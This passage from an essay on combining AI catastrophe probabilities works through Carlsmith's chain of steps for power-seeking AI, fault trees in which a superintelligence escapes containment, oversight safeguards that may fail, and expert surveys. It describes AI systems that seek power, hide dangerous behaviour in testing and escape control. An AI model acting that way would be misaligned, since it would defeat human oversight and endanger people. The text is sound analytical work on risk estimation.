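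Soares raises this objection and accepts that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the US government's poor response to COVID-19. His figure of over 90 percent therefore depends much more on this pessimism than on the length of his list.

A commenter on the essay, titotal, objected that Soares had also left out the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human reasoning is weak enough for an early AGI to win. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument for a related but different claim, that AI might quickly outperform people in science and engineering. AI has many possible advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough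 for this.

A risk estimate based on Sotala's list would be too low if he missed a pathway to catastrophe, while one based on Soares's list would be too high if he missed a way to survive.

### Five pathways with known probabilities

Suppose the probabilities of five pathways over the next century are as follows. The figures are invented.

| Pathway | Probability |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule by one power | 3% |
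| Mass withdrawal into AI-made pleasure | 2% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 4% |
| War between AI systems | 5% |
| Failure of an AI that people depend on | 1% |

The example leaves out AI systems that seize their own reward signal, since that route leads to catastrophe mainly through a deliberate takeover.

If the pathways are mutually exclusive, no future contains two of them, and the total is

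3 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 15 percent.

If they are independent, the easiest way to find the total is to calculate the probability of avoiding all five and subtract it from 1:

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.142, or 14.2 percent.

The two answers are close because independent events with small probabilities rarely happen together. With larger probabilities, adding greatly overstates the total. Five independent pathways at 30 percent each add up to 150 percent, but the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 83 percent.

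Often nobody knows how the pathways are related. It is still possible to put limits on the total. For two events, the union formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term is there because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the futures that contain both events twice. With five pathways, adding likewise counts some futures more than once but never misses any, so the total can't be more than 15 percent. It also can't be less than 5 percent, because every future with an AI war has at least one of the pathways. In general,

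largest single probability ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the probabilities,

with the total never above 100 percent.

The total is at its upper limit of 15 percent if no two pathways ever occur together, and at its lower limit of 5 percent if the other four occur only in futures that also have an AI war. Narrowing this range requires some information about how the pathways are related.

### Figures that don't belong in the same sum

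The calculation works only if every figure covers the same period and the same kind of outcome, and rests on the same assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that differ in these ways. For example, Caplan's 5 percent for lasting totalitarianism covers a thousand years, Greenblatt's 25 percent for extinction assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and Cohen's 39 percent assumes that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Adding these figures gives 69 percent, which is not a meaningful probability.

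Sienicki and Sienicki also divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that don't. If C is such a catastrophe and E is an existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

The two parts are mutually exclusive by definition, so their probabilities can always be added. The second part includes the gradual, peaceful loss of human influence, which an estimate based only on disasters would miss.

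### A common cause

A common cause is a condition that makes several pathways more likely at once. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that poorly controlled advanced AI arrives. If it does, each pathway is five times as likely as in the table, and if it doesn't, none of them can happen. The probability of an AI war is then 25 percent if such AI arrives. The overall probability is still 0.2 × 25 = 5 percent, and the other four figures in the table are also unchanged.

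Suppose too that the pathways are independent of one another once poorly controlled AI has arrived. The total is then

0.2 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2 × 0.564 ≈ 0.113.

The total falls from 14.2 to 11.3 percent even though no single pathway has become less likely. Across 1,000 possible futures, the five pathways occur 150 times in all, however they are related. If they are independent, those 150 occurrences are spread over about 142 futures. If they share the common cause, they all fall within the 200 futures that have poorly controlled AI, so they coincide more often and affect only about 113 futures.

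The effect is larger when the common cause is rarer and more powerful:

| Probability of the common cause | Each pathway becomes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No common cause | – | 14.2% |
| 20% | 5 times as likely | 11.3% |
| 10% | 10 times as likely | 8.5% |
| 5% | 20 times as likely | 5.0% |

In the last row, an AI war is certain whenever the common cause is present, so the total reaches its lower limit. A weaker common cause has less effect. If each pathway could happen without poorly controlled AI but was three times as likely with it, the total would be about 13.4 percent.

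The comparison keeps the five individual probabilities fixed, so it doesn't show that a common cause makes the world safer. Someone who had overlooked the common cause when estimating the probabilities might need to raise all five, and the total could go up.

### Why one danger is evidence of others

Because the dangers share this cause, learning that one will occur should make people more worried about the rest. In the example, an AI war can happen only if poorly controlled AI has arrived, so anyone who learned that a war was going to happen would raise their estimate of the probability of permanent rule from 3 to 15 percent. Their estimate of the probability that at least one of the other four pathways occurs would rise from about 8 to 42 percent.

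A warning sign short of catastrophe can have a similar effect. Suppose a serious incident is three times as likely in a world heading for poorly controlled AI as in one that isn't. After the incident, the probability of poorly controlled AI rises from 20 to about 43 percent. Every pathway becomes about twice as likely, and the total rises from 11.3 to 24.2 percent.

Evidence that developers can control advanced AI likewise lowers all five probabilities together. A common cause can make the total probability lower, even though one danger is evidence of others, because it concentrates the bad outcomes in fewer futures. Any sign of one bad outcome then suggests that the world is heading for one of those futures.

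Pathways can also be linked through an assumption that their probability estimates share. If every estimate assumes that advanced AI will arrive this century, and it doesn't, they will all have been too high. The method used for the common cause in the example also works for this assumption.

### Pathways that compete in time

Some pathways exclude each other only because whichever happens first prevents the other. If an AI war killed everyone in 2060, no one would be left to lose influence in 2080. Medical statisticians call such dangers competing risks. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* gives the example of a cancer patient who dies of something else, so nobody observes when the cancer would have been fatal.

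To deal with this, statisticians use hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that none of the competing events has happened yet. As *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* explains, the hazards of the separate causes add up. If they stay constant, the probability of avoiding every event for a time t is

S(t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ)t).

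Suppose the 5 percent figure for AI war is its probability over a century in a world with no other dangers. Its hazard is then 0.0513 per century, because exp(−0.0513) = 0.95. The hazards of all five pathways add up to 0.1528, and exp(−0.1528) ≈ 0.858, so the total probability is 14.2 percent, as before.

The probability that war is the first of the five to happen is its share of the combined hazard multiplied by the total:

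(0.0513/0.1528) × 14.2 ≈ 4.8 percent.

The probability that war is the first pathway to cause a catastrophe is 4.8 percent. This is slightly below 5 percent because in a few futures another pathway causes one before the war can start. The figures for the other pathways, in the order of the table, are 2.8, 1.9, 3.8 and 0.9 percent. The five figures don't overlap, so they can be added directly, for a total of 14.2 percent.

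*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns that researchers sometimes mistake the first kind of figure, which describes a hypothetical world without competing events, for the actual probability. A forecaster who says "5 percent" for AI war could mean either kind. If all five figures in the example already accounted for other pathways happening first, the total would be 15 percent instead of 14.2.

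The difference is small over a century but grows with time. If the hazards in the example never changed, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually, and removing the danger of AI war would only lengthen the average wait from about 650 to 985 years. The gain could be permanent if the hazards eventually faded, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect.

### Pathways that cause or prevent one another

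One pathway can also lead to another even if the two have no common cause. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a war between great powers as a common example. Sotala describes a similar process, in which an AI disaster that kills "only" tens of millions of people disrupts institutions so badly that they fail to stop a second AI project from going out of control.

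How much it helps to prevent one pathway depends on why it occurs together with another. Of the 100 futures described at the start, 5 have an AI war, 3 have permanent rule and 2 have both, so 6 have at least one. Suppose that in those 2 futures with both, the winner of the war became the permanent ruler and could not have done so without the war. Preventing the war would then save all 5 futures that had one, leaving 1 future with permanent rule.

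Now suppose that poor control of AI caused both the war and the permanent rule. The probabilities are the same as before, but preventing the war would save only 3 futures, because in the other 2 one power would still come to rule permanently.

One danger might even prevent another. Suppose 8 of the 100 futures have either a war or permanent rule, and none has both. In 2 of the 5 futures with a war, the war destroys a power that was about to take over the world for good. Without the war, those 2 futures would end in permanent rule, so preventing all 5 wars would reduce the number of bad futures only from 8 to 5.

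### What removing one pathway achieves

A project that eliminated a 5 percent pathway might therefore lower the total risk by less than 5 percentage points. The next table applies this to all five pathways, assuming that removing AI war leaves the probabilities of the other four unchanged:

| How the pathways are related | Total with AI war | Total without it | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
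| Mutually exclusive | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| Independent | 14.2% | 9.7% | 4.5 |
| Common cause with probability 0.2 | 11.3% | 8.4% | 2.9 |
| Each pathway occurs only with every likelier one | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 |

If poorly controlled AI is a common cause of the pathways, halving its probability would cut the total to about 5.6 percent, which is lower than removing AI war altogether would achieve. A project aimed at one pathway can still be worthwhile if it is much cheaper or more likely to work. A project aimed at AI war could also lower the total by more than 5 points if smaller wars make other pathways more likely.

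Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people handle the independent case. Across their experiments, 2,072 participants divided budgets between several risks. In the first experiment, they had an imaginary $100 million to minimize the chance that any of three independent disasters happened. On average, people spread the money too evenly. They responded to how much each risk could be reduced, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

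A small increase in the chance of surviving one risk can help more than a large increase in the chance of surviving another. Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent, while raising the second to 80 percent gives 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent.

This matters much less when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the experiments, Elga agreed that the difference is modest for risks below about 10 percent. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement to the first is worth 10 percent more than the same improvement to the second. In the five-pathway example, independence reduces the benefit of a project against AI war by only half a percentage point, while the common cause reduces it by more than two.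 Shared causes therefore matter more to the choice between projects than the arithmetic of independent risks does.

### Whether a long list of pathways is evidence

A list of pathways can grow without anyone learning anything new about the world. Sotala's summary table, for example, gives nine sources of dangerous capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, two levels of strategic advantage, and a choice between one AI and several. Picking one entry from each gives

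9 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 324 scenarios.

If the scenarios were mutually exclusive and each had a probability of 0.1 percent, the total would be about 32 percent. At 0.01 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. The total depends entirely on which figure is used, and few people could say which is more accurate for a particular scenario.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the EA Forum, makes this objection in general terms. Slightly overestimating each item in a long disjunctive list makes the total far too high, just as slightly underestimating each step in a long conjunctive argument makes the total far too low. The post adds that people usually just say the case is disjunctive without adding up the probabilities, so the exaggeration goes unnoticed.

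Dividing a pathway into more detailed versions shouldn't raise its probability. If AI war has a probability of 5 percent, then dividing it into ten kinds of AI war should still give a total of 5 percent. People tend to give a higher total when someone splits a question into parts. A new pathway should raise the total only if it covers futures that the existing pathways leave out.

The reply, which the post itself accepts, is that a long list leads to an error only if its author has overestimated the entries. Critics also can't assume that the total is too high just because the list is long, since it may omit pathways that nobody has thought of. Settling the matter requires examining the evidence for each entry and how far the entries overlap.

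Implausible pathways also don't change the lower limit on the total. Someone with good reason to put the risk from AI war at 5 percent should put the total risk at 5 percent or more, even if they find every other pathway on the list implausible.

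## Multiplying steps: chains, fault trees and networks

A total such as 14.2 percent is only as reliable as the estimates for the separate pathways, and nobody can get those by counting past cases. The usual method is to break a pathway into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

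| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
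| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Carlsmith doubted steps 3 and 5 most. On step 3, he expected developers to find it very hard to give a system exactly the goals they intended, but he thought they might still remove most of the dangerous behaviour in testing unless the system successfully hid it. On step 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than losing control of the world.

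The result is unstable. Carlsmith got about 1 percent with low figures at every step and about 40 percent with high ones, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six steps. He invited readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress. A reader who is now certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070, and keeps his other figures, gets 7.9 percent.

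### What the chain leaves out

Carlsmith called his result a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if one of the steps failed. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. His chain therefore covers little beyond the deliberate-targeting scenario, so a low result is no reason to think that a permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of influence is unlikely.

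Nate Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that this method gives answers that are much too low, partly because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, for instance, even if it didn't look attractive to deploy. Soares also argued that the later probabilities should be higher. If the first few steps come true, whatever caused them probably makes the remaining steps likely too. (He added that long chains tempt people into low answers, a bias known as the multiple-stage fallacy.)

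Carlsmith answered that almost any story of an AI takeover includes the last three steps, and he doubted that the missing routes carried anything like half of the risk. The numbers support him on this point. When Soares put his own figures into the same six steps, he chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which give 69 percent. That is about 13 times Carlsmith's result without adding a single route. Steps 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of more than 5. (The comparison is rough, because Soares was thinking of a slightly different class of dangerous systems.)

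The disagreement about step 5 is mostly about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a survivable disaster may never come. If one did come, he expects people not to act on the warning. COVID-19 did about $10 trillion of damage, and he predicted that the world still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed how countries treated nuclear power. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and threats of war against anyone who broke them. But he also said he was considering a higher figure for step 5.

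Soares also suggested writing survival as a chain of requirements, the approach he later took in his 2022 essay. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all of them.

### Four safeguards that must all fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their model any one of four safeguards is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
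- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the safeguards to coins that humanity tosses in turn. The first head ends the game and humanity survives. If all four land tails, humanity is destroyed. When each safeguard has the same probability s of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is

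(1 − s)⁴.

| Success at each safeguard | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

The safeguards can have different chances of success. Someone who trusts mainly in alignment might give them 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, in the order listed, which makes the probability of doom 21.6 percent. Someone who puts more hope in a ban might choose 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which makes it 47.9 percent.

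Two of the paper's other figures are wrong. For success rates between 5 and 25 percent, the preprint gives a range of roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the range should start at about 32 percent, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. (A lower figure of 24 percent would need a success rate of 30 percent.) The preprint also says the person in the 90 percent row thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the person in the 10 percent row does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of doom. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 percent, a ratio of about 3.

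Neither slip affects the main conclusion, which is that it takes a lot of confidence to put the risk below 5 percent. To get even as low as 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must also think there is at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work if it does, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the conclusion depends on the list of safeguards being more or less complete. A fifth safeguard that also worked half the time would lower the 6.25 percent in the table to 3.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues mention that other survival stories could be added, but don't calculate the effect.

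Strengthening one safeguard could also weaken another. In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Suppose that all four safeguards start at 50 percent, and that better safety technology raises oversight to 60 percent but lowers the chance of a ban to 35 percent. Doom then becomes slightly more likely:

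0.5 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6.5 percent.

"Doom" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes what Cappelen and colleagues call mere loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would count that as permanent disempowerment if people could never regain their influence. The definition concerns domination by AI systems, so it also seems to exclude a human dictatorship that used AI to rule forever.

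### Fault trees

A chain allows only one way of reaching each step. Engineers represent alternatives with a fault tree, which has the disaster at the top and branches down into the events that could produce it. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen to produce the event above them, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough. Engineers have long used fault trees to assess the safety of nuclear power plants.

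Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world, and then causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence at all.
2. People build a "seed AI" that is able to start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
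5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The top of the tree is therefore a conjunctive model like Carlsmith's, and the alternatives come lower down. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be a copy of a human brain. The copy would need a detailed scan, a way to digitize the scan, and a working simulation.

The containment branch shows how the gates work. Containment fails if the AI's self-improvement gets past any limits on it AND the resulting superintelligence is uncontained. The limits can fail in a fast takeoff OR a slow one. The superintelligence is uncontained if nobody tried to contain it OR it escapes.

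Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 20 percent and a slow one 40 percent. Only one of them can happen, so together they have a probability of 60 percent. Suppose too that after a takeoff there is a 25 percent chance that nobody has tried to contain the AI, and a 40 percent chance that it escapes if somebody has. Then it is uncontained with probability

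0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55,

and containment as a whole fails with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 33 percent. If review boards made every project use containment, one of five interventions in the model, this would fall to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent. A tree with numbers in it can thus compare policies as well as estimate a risk.

The branch for safe goals is much less certain. Barrett and Baum list three lines of effort: mathematical proofs before launch, training the AI towards safe goals as it grows, and anything else. Each could fail in five ways (no attempt, bad theory, bad implementation, interference by an adversary, or something else), either before or during takeoff, which makes 30 points of failure.

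They also drew a second version of the branch, with four measures that developers could build into the seed AI, such as goals that stay the same as the AI changes. They didn't know whether one measure would be enough or developers would need all four, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently of the others. The defence then fails 6.25 percent of the time if one working measure is enough, because all four would have to fail, and 93.75 percent of the time if developers need all four. More precise figures for the separate measures would help little until researchers know which gate is right.

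The tree has no branch for harm from AI less capable than a superintelligence, including war between ordinary military systems. It also assumes that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum adopted this as a starting point without endorsing it and acknowledged that others would disagree. A superintelligence that ruled humanity forever and treated people kindly would therefore not count as the catastrophe at the top of the tree.

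### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

A simple fault tree treats its lowest events as independent, but one weakness can make several of them more likely. A Bayesian network can include such shared causes. It is a diagram in which each event is a node and arrows run from causes to their effects. Each node has a table listing the event's probability for every combination of its causes.

Take the four safeguards again, and suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a reckless race between AI developers. In a race each safeguard fails with probability 80 percent, and without one it fails with probability 20 percent. Considered separately, each fails half the time, so someone who treated them as independent would put doom at 6.25 percent. The network gives

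0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 20.6 percent,

more than three times as much. A common cause lowered the total for the five pathways, where any one was enough for catastrophe. Here it raises the risk, because all four safeguards have to fail together.

Cappelen and colleagues' formula can give the same answer because it uses the probability that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In this example, those probabilities are 50, 68, 76 and 79 percent. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that a race is the explanation, which is what Soares meant about the later steps of a chain. Few people would guess such figures without first working out the effect of the race.

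Barrett and Baum had already used influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for decisions, to connect their interventions to the tree. In 2022 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project published a much wider map of the main disagreements about advanced AI and how they depend on one another, with software that could take probability estimates. The map made it easier to see which disagreements mattered to a conclusion, but experts still had to supply the probabilities.

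Choosing the nodes also takes research. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled forecasters to find events that would greatly change their views of AI risk. The researchers developed 75 questions from the interviews and arranged them in simplified Bayesian networks. A network built this way focuses on events that people could observe in time to act.

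### Models with data behind them

The newest quantitative models cover much narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a six-step method. The researchers choose representative kinds of cyberattack and model each one. They then estimate the risk without AI from reports on real attacks, past cases and expert review, and record it as a Bayesian network. Next they pick indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores, and estimate how much a given score would raise each probability in the network. Finally, they combine the estimates into a range for the overall risk.

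These models start from real attacks, a starting point Carlsmith did not have. Their weakest step is converting a test score into an attacker's chance of success, which still depends on judgement. Review was also fairly limited, since only one expert checked each of the starting models.

A Bayesian network can also take in new evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for AI partly because developers can update an estimate each time they test a model or see it do something unexpected.

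Experts are scarce, however, and few know both AI and the field where it might do harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some researchers have started asking language models for the probabilities instead. In cybersecurity, the models' answers were consistent with one another and changed in plausible directions. Participants at the workshop behind the report were interested, but some worried that nobody had shown the answers to be accurate. A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

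### Monte Carlo simulation

People who give 40 percent as the probability of a step often mean something like "between 10 and 70 percent". Monte Carlo simulation keeps that uncertainty in the calculation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the overall risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often each level of risk comes up.

A small example can be worked out exactly. Suppose a chain has six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. That makes 64 equally likely combinations:

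| Steps at 80% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 26.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | 0.1% or less |

The average risk is 1.6 percent, the same as for six steps at 50 percent each, but the risk is 0.4 percent or less in 42 of the 64 combinations. The seven combinations in the first two rows account for about two-thirds of the total. A low probability at any step lowers the whole product, and no other step can exceed 100 percent to compensate.

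Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied this idea to Carlsmith's chain, using a range of answers for each step. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3 percent, and gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate. The essay was entered in a contest whose organizers had treated 7 to 35 percent as a plausible range.

Critics accepted that the results were skewed but objected to how Bates reduced them to a single estimate. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, whereas the ordinary average of the simulated risks was just under 10 percent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and the other with a 50 percent risk, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1, is about 0.1, which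 corresponds to a probability of only 9 percent.

One critic showed that the essay's own results contradict the headline figure. They included a 7.6 percent chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least

0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 percent,

so the total can't be 1.6 percent. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine the opinions of several forecasters who are all estimating the same thing. But when the figures describe different worlds we might be living in, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average.

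A second problem is that the simulation picked the value for each step separately, although people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. If the steps in the six-step example are either all at 20 percent or all at 80, the average risk rises from 1.6 to 13.1 percent. With Bates's data, multiplying each person's own answers raised the average from just under 10 to about 17 percent, and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Modellers can allow for this correlation with a shared cause in a Bayesian network or with a copula, a function that makes uncertain quantities tend to rise and fall together.

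Bates's skewed distribution is still useful. If most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether we live in one of them is very valuable. But the skew towards low risk comes from the model's conjunctive structure. In a disjunctive model with uncertain inputs, one bad input shrinks the chance of avoiding every danger, so the same method can skew the distribution towards high risk.

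### Disempowerment without a disaster

More accurate inputs don't help if the model leaves out an outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 formula can be used to check for this, because it adds the existential risk that involves a civilization-scale catastrophe to the risk that doesn't. They give no estimates, so suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent, that it leads to an existential outcome 20 percent of the time, and that humanity has a 4 percent chance of permanently losing its influence without any catastrophe. The first part is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent, and the total is 6 percent. Analysts who started from a list of disasters and asked how each might end would report 2 percent and miss two-thirds of the risk.

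The formula also shows why the chance of recovering from a catastrophe without permanent loss is a poor measure of progress. Suppose better safeguards halve the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, but prevent mostly milder ones, so that the probability of a catastrophe causing permanent loss falls only from 2 to 1.8 percent. Both risks have fallen, but the chance of recovering from a catastrophe has dropped from 80 to 64 percent because the remaining ones are harder to recover from.

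None of the three models of superintelligent or power-seeking AI clearly accounts for a peaceful, gradual loss of human influence. If people willingly handed over one decision after another, the damage might never reach the trillion dollars that step 4 of Carlsmith's chain requires, and the chain would stop there. Cappelen and colleagues would count the result as survival as long as people kept enough freedom in their private lives. In Barrett and Baum's tree, losing control does not count as a catastrophe, and the AI has to become superintelligent first.

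Gradual disempowerment is hard to model with a Bayesian network because it depends on losses that reinforce one another, and the network's arrows can't form a loop. A modeller has to repeat the same nodes for each year or decade. For risks that involve feedback, Chin recommends other methods, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions across a whole system rather than following a single line of events.

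A rough figure is still possible. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this route as three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence as a result, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Invented probabilities of 50, 40 and 20 percent for these steps multiply to the 4 percent used above. The last step has the least evidence behind it, and the result changes in proportion to its probability. If that probability were 50 percent instead of 20, the result would be 10 percent.

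## What experts estimate, and how the way of asking changes it

Researchers mostly get the probabilities for a chain or a fault tree by asking experts. The usual question covers every kind of AI catastrophe at once. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest such surveys. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. We can't tell from their answers whether they had in mind a takeover, a war or a slow loss of influence.

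### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe an early attempt to find out. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers were to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

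- Superintelligence: a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AIs: developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control of the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
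- Misuse: people deliberately misuse AI in some other way.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five, and 20 percent for "other scenarios".

These medians add up to 82.5 percent at most, which is not a mistake. A median is the middle answer, and middle answers needn't add up to 100 even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people divide 100 percent among three scenarios:

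| | Takeover | War | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second person | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Third person | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

The real respondents disagreed in much the same way. Every scenario was given 70 percent or more by at least one respondent, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three options 10 percent or less. The median estimate for the first three scenarios combined was 50 percent, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5 percent.

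The answers are also shares that assume a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. If someone gives war a 10 percent share, they think the chance of such a war is 0.5 percent if they put the total risk at 5 percent, and 5 percent if they put it at 50 percent.

The war figure does not cover a war between AI systems, because the survey described humans fighting humans. A war between AI systems would fall under "other", along with a civilization that withdraws into pleasure and the failure of an AI that people depend on. Permanent rule by one power might count as misuse or as "other", depending on how it came about. Of the pathways that need neither a hostile AI nor hostile people, only the gradual loss of influence had its own entry.

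Some respondents were unsure what to include. The definition covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Newer studies that separate causes

The newest studies separate causes in other ways, and none of them repeats the 2020 question. The most detailed is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, each expert covering only the risks they knew about. For each one they estimated the chance of a catastrophe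 within five years:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is about a hundredth of what COVID-19 cost, so most of these catastrophes would be nowhere near existential. "Centralization of power" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so its 18 percent is not an estimate of how likely permanent rule by one power is.

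It is tempting to combine the rows. If the five risks in the table with a decimal place were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 ≈ 63 percent.

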